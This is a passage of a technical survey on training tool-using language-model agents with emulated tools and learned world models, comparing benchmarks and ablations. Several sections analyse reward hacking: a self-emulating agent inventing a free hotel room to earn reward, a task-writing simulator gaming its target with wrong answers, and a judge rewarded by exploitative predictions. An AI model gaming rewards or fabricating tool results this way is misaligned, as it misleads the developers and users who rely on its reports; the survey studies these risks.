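SynthAgent, by Lyu and colleagues, uses synthetic tasks and tools only for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-235B wrote 15,096 tasks, each based on a description of a fictional person and supplied with about four tools of its own. It then moved important details from the instructions to a simulated user, so the agent has to ask the user for them. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, simulates both the user and the tools, using a table of past calls to keep its answers consistent.

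The same 30-billion-parameter model grades each rollout with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{no forbidden action}] \cdot \frac{S + Q}{2}$$

where $S$ is the share of subgoals completed and $Q$ the share of required questions that the agent asked. In one task, the agent has to produce a family newsletter from an older person's voice message. It must never transcribe a recording longer than 90 seconds or one whose length it hasn't confirmed. There are seven subgoals and five required questions. An agent that completes five subgoals and asks three of the questions earns 0.66, but it earns nothing if it transcribes the message without checking its length.

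Invented facts affect this reward less than they affect a single judgement of success, because some subgoals, such as asking about the length, can be checked in the agent's own messages. Subgoals such as finding a suitable quotation still depend on what the emulated tool returns.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 datasets. Seven of these are tool-use tests from τ²-bench and the Berkeley benchmark, which both run real code. On those seven, training raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's average from about 24 to 42.9 and the 14-billion-parameter agent's from 30.6 to 46.3. Qwen3-32B without this training scored 36.0, and an 8-billion-parameter agent trained on 30,000 open-source mathematics and search examples scored 31.7.

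The other seven datasets cover mathematics and web search. SynthAgent also did well on these, but 4,000 of its training examples were mathematics or search problems that the agent solved in a real Python environment, so the gains are poor evidence that training with emulated tools helps. The ablations, shown here for the 8-billion-parameter agent, suggest that those examples also account for part of the improvement in tool use.

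| Training data | Airline | Telecom | Shop | Berkeley, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With emulated tools, full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With emulated tools, missing details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Two thirds of the gain on the Berkeley tasks came without any emulated tools. Adding them hardly changed the scores when the agent received full instructions, and nearly all of their benefit appeared when it had to question a user. The agent may have learned mainly to ask for missing information, which τ²-bench rewards, and less about interpreting tool responses. The ablation is also consistent with Lyu and colleagues' explanation that full instructions make the attempts so similar that GRPO has little to compare.

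With 5,000 tasks, agents did no better when Qwen3-235B replaced the 30-billion-parameter model as the emulator. The researchers conclude that emulating these tools is mostly a matter of formatting and matching. The result could also mean that the content of the responses mattered little for what the agents were learning.

### TRUSTEE

Tang and colleagues used a much smaller emulator, the open model Qwen3-8B. In their system, TRUSTEE, the model writes the tasks, plays the user, answers the tool calls and judges the result. The only other input is a collection of tool descriptions from a public marketplace, and the tools themselves don't need to work.

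For each task, Qwen3-8B receives a sample of tools and writes the user's goal, a description of the user, an opening message and a list of tools the agent should need. The agent sees only the tools and the conversation. The judge also sees the goal and the expected tools, and gives a score of 1, 0 or −1.

Since all of this is generated during training, the difficulty can follow the agent's progress. Difficulty $D$ changes after each round according to the average reward $\bar{r}$:

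$$D_{n+1} = \begin{cases} D_n + 3 & \text{if } \bar{r}_n > 0.5 \\ D_n - 3 & \text{if } \bar{r}_n < 0 \\ D_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A higher value means more tools, longer conversations, vaguer users and less detailed instructions for the agent. The judge also becomes stricter. At first the agent only has to meet the user's goal, but later it must also use the expected tools, invent nothing, avoid unnecessary calls and work efficiently. About half the time, the system draws some settings at random from easier levels to keep the tasks varied.

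| Agent | Berkeley, simple calls | Berkeley, multi-turn | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.4 → 83.9 | 0.0 → 7.9 | 26.0 → 32.0 | 4.4 → 5.3 | 1.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8 → 89.0 | 32.1 → 35.6 | 22.0 → 22.0 | 27.2 → 28.1 | 9.7 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 → 89.7 | 39.9 → 46.4 | 24.0 → 26.0 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 15.8 → 17.5 |

The base model's large gain is less impressive when compared with the last row. Before TRUSTEE, the base model hadn't been trained to follow instructions or write tool calls. Afterward, it handled simple calls almost as well as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but its multi-turn score was still far lower.

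The last row is the most interesting because Qwen3-8B learned from an environment run by a copy of itself. Its multi-turn score rose by 6.5 points, or about 52 of 800 tasks, which is 2.6 standard errors if the tests were independent. On τ²-bench, the agent completed only six more of 278 tasks, which could easily be chance.

The ablations cast some doubt even on the multi-turn gain. Keeping every setting at maximum difficulty lowered the score from 46.4 to 41.5. Keeping only the number of tools at its maximum lowered it to 27.4, although this should be the milder change. Chance differences between training runs may therefore exceed the gain, and the researchers trained each version only once.

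As with SynthAgent, a stronger emulator brought no consistent benefit. With a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in all four roles, the Qwen3-8B agent's multi-turn score was 41.3, lower than with the small emulator, while the 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose slightly, from 35.6 to 37.9. The larger model also wrote different tasks and may have judged more strictly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool-response quality. In the Qwen Team's experiment on everyday digital tasks, however, a more accurate emulator produced a better agent.

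The small judge is a weak point. On 410 rollouts labelled by a rule-based program, it gave a positive reward to 93 percent of the correct ones, but 28 percent of its positive rewards went to rollouts labelled as wrong. Some of those labels were too strict. The researchers hand-checked 20 rollouts labelled as wrong and found that half were correct.

### An agent that emulates its own tools

EnvACE goes further than TRUSTEE by using one model, with a single set of parameters, as both agent and emulator. The model writes a tool call, switches roles to write the response, and then continues as the agent. Training on a successful rollout makes both its tool calls and its invented responses more likely.

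Using one model as both agent and emulator creates an obvious opportunity to cheat. If the model invents a free room in a full hotel and the judge accepts the booking, training reinforces the invented response as well as the tool call. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report better results in real test environments. Their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 36.7 on τ²-bench, compared with 31.2 after ordinary GRPO and 35.5 when separate models played the two roles. A 4-billion-parameter version, however, hardly improved on τ²-bench, and its multi-turn score on the Berkeley benchmark fell from 37.3 to 29.6.

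Another test suggests that the invented responses had become more useful. An agent's τ²-bench score rose from 31.4 to 38.0 when the trained model rehearsed each task twice before the agent acted, but only to 32.2 when the original model did. The researchers ran this test only once and didn't compare the invented responses with real ones.

### When the test also uses the emulator

In October 2025, Wang, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained without real tools could match agents with live search. One model invents tools for each question, another writes the agent's steps, and a third, the ToolActor, writes the tool responses from its own knowledge. The researchers kept the roughly 60 percent of rollouts that had a correct final answer, no format errors and two to twelve tool calls. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B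 on 100,000 of these, then trained it further using GRPO with a reward based mainly on matching the true answer.

On four sets of questions that require several facts, the agent gave exactly the right answer 29.4 percent of the time on average. ZeroSearch and another agent with access to real search both scored 29.3 percent. But the agent used emulated tools during the test as well as in training, so its score measures the combined knowledge of the agent and the ToolActor and doesn't show that the agent can use a search engine.

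In one published example, an agent asked for the top-ranked chess player queries an invented ranking service, and the ToolActor returns Magnus Carlsen with a rating of 2882 and a date in November 2023. The name is right, but the rating is his peak from 2014. The agent then calls a summary tool. The ToolActor also emulates this tool, with instructions to extract the essential answer, so the emulator can answer the question itself.

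Without tools, the agent's score fell on every set, for instance from 40.0 to 20.7 percent on Bamboogle. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the generated tools matter, but losing access to the ToolActor's knowledge would have the same effect. The agent did worst on MuSiQue, where it scored 10.5 percent and the agents with real search scored 18 percent. MuSiQue's questions may be the hardest to answer from memory.

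In the ablations, practice with emulated responses clearly helped the agent perform in the emulated environment. Fine-tuning alone gave an average of 16.6 percent, and adding reinforcement learning nearly doubled that. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached 24.9 percent.

### How strong the evidence is

| System | Real tools in the test | Control with real training tools | Stronger models involved |
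|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-SFT | Yes, in the same domains as the seeds | Equal numbers of seed rollouts | GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the rollouts |
| Simia-RL | Yes | Yes, on OfficeBench | o4-mini answered and graded |
| SynthAgent | Yes | No | A 235B model wrote the tasks |
| TRUSTEE with Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | None during training |
| EnvACE | Yes | No | A 30B model graded |
| Wang and colleagues' system | No | No | Possibly, in the fine-tuning data |

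Five of the six systems were evaluated on a test whose tools didn't depend on the emulator. The results show that agents trained this way learn more than the emulator's quirks. They are much weaker evidence that emulated responses are as good as real ones, because the only direct control for reinforcement learning was on OfficeBench, where the difference was about five tasks.

In TRUSTEE, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base twice with tools from EnvScaler, once using EnvScaler's executable services and once using Qwen3-8B to emulate the tools.

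| Berkeley benchmark | Tools run as code | Tools emulated |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calls, curated | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| Simple calls, from real users | 62.0 | 51.2 |
| Multi-turn | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The tasks, rewards and test prompts also differed, so the 11-point gap on users' calls doesn't measure how much emulation hurts performance. The multi-turn scores are too low to tell the methods apart. The multi-turn score of 7.9 from TRUSTEE's usual tools, which need little stored state, may be more informative. The emulated EnvScaler tools depend on stored state, but they also came from a much smaller collection.

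Training in environments backed by code doesn't guarantee a better agent. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 generated environments that use code and databases, which keep state more reliably than a language model. When Xu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter agent trained in these environments, it scored 31.2 on τ²-bench, compared with 30.0 for the same model before this training. The choice of tasks may matter more than whether a program or a language model produces the responses.

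Much of Simia-SFT's gain probably comes from copying a stronger model, since the method trains the agent directly on tool calls and reasoning by GPT-5 and o4-mini. With 15,000 rollouts from each model, the agent trained on GPT-5's rollouts averaged 35.1 on τ²-bench, compared with 24.4 for the agent trained on o4-mini's. GPT-5 is also better than o4-mini at these tasks.

Imitation of a larger model explains less of SynthAgent's improvement. Fine-tuning on rollouts by Qwen3-235B helped far less than reinforcement learning with the same number of tasks. Both SynthAgent models also beat Qwen3-235B on the telecom tasks (38.2 and 44.7 against 37.7), which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve. Qwen3-235B still influenced training through its tasks and the rubrics derived from its rollouts.

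Copying a stronger model probably doesn't explain TRUSTEE's result with Qwen3-8B, because the agent and the emulator started as the same model. A larger model only helped to remove poor tool descriptions beforehand. But the gain on τ²-bench was also by far the smallest, about 2 points, compared with 24 for SynthAgent's 8-billion-parameter agent on the same three domains. This difference would be expected if stronger models supply much of what these agents learn, but the studies used different training tasks and baselines, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Researchers could test this by training one agent on a fixed set of tasks with a program as the judge, varying only whether code, a small model or a large model answers the calls, and repeating each run several times.

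## Training agents on experience from learned world models

Reinforcement learning needs tool responses, tasks, and a reward for each attempt, and it works best when the tasks are neither trivial nor impossible for the agent. A language world model can supply all of these. TRUSTEE gets them from a small general-purpose model. Other systems first train a world model on recordings of the target environment, and some keep training it as the agent improves.

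### How DreamGym works

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, presented DreamGym, which trains an agent by repeating four steps:

1. The agent attempts each task several times. After every action, an "experience model" predicts the next state and the reward.
2. GRPO or Proximal Policy Optimization updates the agent.
3. The system selects the tasks with the most varied rewards, and the experience model writes harder versions of them.
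4. The new rollouts go into a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the experience model consults.

The prediction in the first step amounts to

$$(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) \sim M_{\text{exp}}(\,\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, x, e_1, \ldots, e_k)$$

where $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ the action, $x$ the task and $e_1, \ldots, e_k$ the most similar steps in the buffer. The model reasons in writing before it predicts. The reward is 1 if the final step completes the task and 0 in all other cases.

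The experience model generates states as simplified text. For a web shop, it lists products and buttons and leaves out the page's code, so it has less to learn. Real pages must be converted to the same format before the agent can use them.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the experience model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,600 recorded rollouts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as forums and online shops. The recordings mix skilled behaviour with random exploration. A stronger language model added an explanation of each transition, and the experience model learned to write the explanation and the next state. For WebShop, they instructed the stronger model to consider whether the agent's search should return the target product. The experience model can therefore learn that a precise query finds the product, but not whether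 the real shop stocks it.

DreamGym's replay buffer starts with real recordings, but everything added during training is synthetic. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, classifies DreamGym as a world model that evolves with the agent because its buffer grows. The synthetic additions keep the examples close to the agent's current behavior, but they add no new evidence about the real environment. An invented room price, for instance, could enter the buffer and later be used as an example.

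### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

DreamGym scores each task by the variance of its rewards over $n$ attempts:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

If the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts at a task, the task scores 0.25, the maximum. One success gives 0.11, and eight successes or none give 0. This scoring suits GRPO because a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal. A separate setting limits the share of synthetic tasks so that the original ones remain in training.

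High variance doesn't always mean a task is instructive, however. A task can also score 0.25 because the emulator answers the same call inconsistently, and the system would then write more tasks like it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, go further and train the task writer itself. Their simulator produces a batch of related tasks with reference answers or other means of checking them, and the agent attempts the batch. If the agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of the tasks, the simulator's reward is

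$$R_{\text{env}} = e^{-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls as success moves away from 50 percent. The simulator then trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned more. On the Berkeley benchmark, an agent trained this way did better than one trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 3.3 times as large.

Guo and colleagues justify the 50 percent target with a proof that the expected squared size of a training update is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. By that measure, a task with a 10 percent chance of success provides 36 percent as much training signal as one with an even chance. But the proof covers a simpler method than GRPO, which they used. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which largely removes this effect within a group. Hard tasks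 then lose training signal mainly through groups in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, 57 percent of groups have mixed results at a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 99 percent at an even chance. Tasks of medium difficulty still provide more training signal, but their advantage is smaller than $p(1-p)$ implies.

The target also leaves a loophole if the simulator writes the reference answers. If an agent can solve every task in a batch but half of the reference answers are wrong, its measured success is 50 percent and the simulator earns the maximum reward.

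### What DreamGym's guarantee requires

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an update made with synthetic experience improves the agent in the real environment:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\geq\; G - \frac{4\gamma V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta - 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward in the real environment, $\pi$ the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. $G$ is the estimated gain in the synthetic environment, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total. The remaining symbols measure what can go wrong:

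- $\delta$ limits how far the update may change the policy in any state, measured by KL divergence.
- $\varepsilon_R$ is the experience model's largest error in predicting a reward.
- $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state.

If $G$ exceeds both penalties, the agent improves in the real environment too. The theorem assumes that both environments use the same simplified states, so errors in details that the simplification removes don't count. An invented room price, for example, counts only if the simplified state includes prices.

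The conditions are hard to meet. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. An $\varepsilon_P$ of only 0.01 produces a penalty of 3.6, and the same penalty applies to every update, although a single update usually improves an agent only slightly. Both errors are also worst cases over all states and actions, so a single exploitable call can make the bound useless, as in the theory of exploitable emulators. The two training algorithms only discourage large policy changes, whereas the theorem requires a firm limit on them. Chen and colleagues write that both model errors can be very small in practice, but their GPT-4o ratings of the experience model measure neither. The theorem shows which errors matter, but the evidence that DreamGym works has to come from the experiments.

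### Results with and without real interaction

The table shows success rates in the real environments, averaged over three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The second column shows the number of real steps used to train the agent.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on recordings | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO, real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
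| GRPO, DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |
| PPO, real environment | 80,000 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 6.3 |
| PPO, DreamGym | 0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 11.8 |
| PPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 12.7 |

On WebShop, purely synthetic training came within three points of real training. On ALFWorld, it was nearly six points worse than real training and no better than fine-tuning on recordings. The zeros in the second column exclude the recordings used to train the experience model, which can then train many agents. Those recordings contain roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps, assuming about ten steps per rollout.

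Agents trained on synthetic experience from DreamGym and then for 5,000 real steps outperformed agents trained for 80,000 real steps in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. This is the most useful result for developers with limited access to a real service. However, the comparison doesn't include an agent trained for only 5,000 real steps, so it doesn't show how much the synthetic phase contributed.

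The WebArena results need more caution. The paper's text reports success rates above 30 percent for DreamGym, but its results table gives 9.1 to 14.5 percent, so the higher figure makes sense only as a relative improvement. The test has 165 tasks, and the average gain over real training with GRPO is about nine tasks. The real training could also run only four sessions at a time, and some rollouts failed or received the wrong grade. These limits fairly reflect how hard WebArena is to use for training, but they make the baseline weak.

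Removing parts of DreamGym lowered success on both web benchmarks:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.9 | 13.3 |
| Without the replay buffer | 59.2 | 9.7 |
| Without new tasks | 57.3 | 7.3 |
| Without reasoning before predictions | 55.8 | 7.3 |

Reasoning mattered most on WebShop. GPT-4o rated predictions made without reasoning as less informative and more likely to contain made-up details. Predictions made without the history were less consistent. Skills carried over between the two web benchmarks, but agents trained on either one did much worse on ALFWorld's household tasks.

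### Drift during training

A world model is most reliable in situations that resemble the recordings it learned from. An agent in training also does things that no recorded agent did, such as cancelling the same booking twice and then paying for it. Li and colleagues' survey describes the resulting drift, which can worsen as a rollout gets longer and as the agent's behaviour changes.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how rollout length affects the training of web agents. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was fine-tuned to describe what changes on a page after an action. During reinforcement learning, the agent acted on the predicted pages, and a model judged whether it had completed the task. Success on real tests was highest when simulated rollouts lasted four to five steps. Shorter rollouts ended before the agent could finish much, and longer ones accumulated errors.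 Many rollouts started from the middle of a real recording to cover later parts of long tasks.

The world model's error rates help explain the limit. It correctly described 97 percent of changes within a page. About 36 percent of actions opened a new page, and a judge considered 12 percent of the predictions for those pages completely wrong. Together, these rates amount to roughly one serious error every 16 steps. If errors were independent, 27 percent of five-step rollouts and 47 percent of ten-step rollouts would contain at least one. The real figures are probably higher, because the test measured single steps from recorded pages.

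Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than they had before this training. Agents clearly improved when about 40 percent of the rollouts were real recordings, and adding further real data helped little.

DynaWeb also compares agents trained against the same model before and after it was fine-tuned as a simulator, with everything else unchanged. The projects on dedicated tool simulators lack this comparison. Ding and colleagues tested the agents on WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses live websites.

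| World model used in training | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent at the start) | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b, prompted | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 31.0 | 35.4 |

The WebVoyager score at the start is the mean of the agent's published scores on 13 sites. The prompted model helped on only one of the two benchmarks, while the fine-tuned model helped on both. This is good evidence that simulator training can be worthwhile, at least for web pages. WebRL, which learns from exploring real web environments, reached 26.7 percent on WebArena in the same tests. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that DreamGym is the only viable way to use reinforcement learning on WebArena, though they tested on a smaller set of tasks.

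Li and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy for drift. One ties the simulator to structured state, such as the SQLite databases in *Agent World Model*. The other restricts what the simulator can output. Code2World, for example, predicts the next screen of an app as HTML code that a browser can display. This rules out malformed screens, and the survey reports more stable rollouts than with free text. But a valid page can still show a free room in a full hotel, so restricting the format seems the weaker protection for a booking service. Li and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep a free-text simulator accurate while the agent explores.

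### Retraining the world model alongside the agent

A developer can also reduce drift by collecting new recordings from the current agent and retraining the world model on them. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this in rounds. An agent based on Llama-3.3-70B attempted 1,516 tasks on real websites, and its successful rollouts trained both the next version of the agent and a world model. The world model then generated further rollouts for the agent to imitate. *WebEvolver* reports a gain of about 10 percent over an agent that improved itself without a world model.

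They argue that invented pages are not a critical problem because the agent has to learn which actions to take, not what pages contain. Tang and colleagues make a similar argument about weather reports, and both arguments are weaker when the right action depends on the state. Training the world model only on successful rollouts may also bias it toward predicting success.

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. Its agent acts in the real environment, but before each action it drafts the action, reads the world model's prediction of the result, and then keeps or changes the draft. Each real response becomes training data for the world model. A teacher copy of the world model, which is given the real response, also guides the predictions token by token.

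The world model's score is its F1 on the facts that an action changes. If a booking should change four stored fields and the prediction includes only three, all correct, the score is 0.86. The same prediction would score 0 under Config Match. The table shows average scores out of 100 on ALFWorld, SciWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench.

| World model's training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
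| None | 26.7 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.9 | 57.3 |
| Real responses to the current agent | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| The same with the teacher copy | 85.4 | 90.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed GPT-5.4, which scored 89.1 without any training. Freezing the world model after its initial training lowered the ALFWorld score by 26.9 percent for the smaller model and 29.1 percent for the larger. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's changing behaviour. But a frozen world model also trains on less data, so part of the loss could occur even if the agent never changed. A better control would keep training the world model on the same number of new recordings, but from the original agent.

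The agents also improved, and the smaller one gained more over the best earlier method. The 4-billion-parameter agent had an average success rate of 60.2 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the best earlier method, while the 8-billion-parameter agent had 72.1 percent, compared with 69.5 percent. COMAP doesn't reduce the number of real calls, since every training step uses the environment. On StableToolBench, even the "real" responses can come from the server's own emulator.

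### When the agent predicts the responses itself

In EnvACE, by Xu and colleagues, one model writes both the tool calls and the responses. Training compares its outputs only with others in the same role:

$$A_{i,m} = R_i - \mu_{\text{role}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, $A_{i,m}$ is the advantage of its $m$-th output, and $\mu_{\text{role}}$ is the average reward across all outputs in that role for the same task.

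The formula shows how strongly training can reinforce an invented response that helps the agent succeed. Suppose the model attempts a booking four times. In one attempt it invents a free room, completes the booking and gets a reward of 1. In the other three it reports that the hotel is full and gets 0. If each attempt contains one such response, the invented room gets an advantage of +0.75 and each "sold out" gets −0.25. Training then makes the model report free rooms more often, whether or not the real hotel has any. A separate emulator with fixed parameters can also report free rooms too often, but the agent's successes don't make it do so more often.

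The agent still improved in real test environments, but unevenly. For Qwen3-8B, success on τ²-bench rose from 28.0 to 44.0 percent on airline tasks and from 41.2 to 48.9 percent on shop tasks, but fell from 20.8 to 17.3 percent on telecom tasks. On VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel, the score rose from 11.4 to 16.0. EnvACE averaged 32.9 across these two benchmarks and the Berkeley benchmark. An agent trained in EnvScaler's executable environments averaged 31.9, but scored higher than EnvACE on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks (52.3 against 45.3).

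Extra rehearsals before the real attempt also helped. On the multi-turn tasks, going from one rehearsal to five raised the score from 42.1 to 49.5 percent when the rehearsals were independent. When each rehearsal built on the previous ones, the score rose less, from 40.1 to 45.3 percent, perhaps because an early false response misled later attempts. Xu and colleagues warn that a rehearsed response is a prediction, not a verified fact, and recommend real execution and checks where mistakes have serious consequences.

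*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, which trains a model to predict how a real environment responds to its actions. The model first acts in the environment to collect real responses, then practises predicting them. A separate model converts the predicted and real responses into vectors, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends on this match, the model isn't rewarded for completing a booking by inventing an available room. The model can then train as an agent, with rewards based on real task success.

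The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-bench:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning to predict the exact response | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then reinforcement learning | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Best method with expert data | 83.3 | 45.0 |

Prediction training made the model a better agent before it received any reward for completing tasks. On τ²-bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9 to 8.8 percent. A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting scored 15.1 on ALFWorld and 32.2 on τ²-bench, so better formatting alone doesn't explain the improvement. RWML also preserved general knowledge better than fine-tuning. After training on ALFWorld, the score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.4 points with RWML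 and 10.1 points with fine-tuning.

The choice of similarity measure greatly affects the agent's performance. When a language model graded the ALFWorld predictions on a continuous scale, the agent scored only 3.6, and the judge sometimes rewarded predictions written to exploit it. Vector similarity can miss small but important differences. "One room left" and "no rooms left" are similar sentences, so a long response that differs only in that detail could pass the threshold, much as other similarity scores failed to detect the altered WebShop page in Huang and colleagues' test.

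RWML's results also depend on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B, better predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions on τ²-bench, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter model improved substantially. Like COMAP, RWML needs an environment that gives real responses. EnvACE doesn't need one during training, so its reward can't distinguish a correct response from a convenient one. A natural next experiment would be to train the environment role with RWML, then hold it fixed while the agent practises against it.
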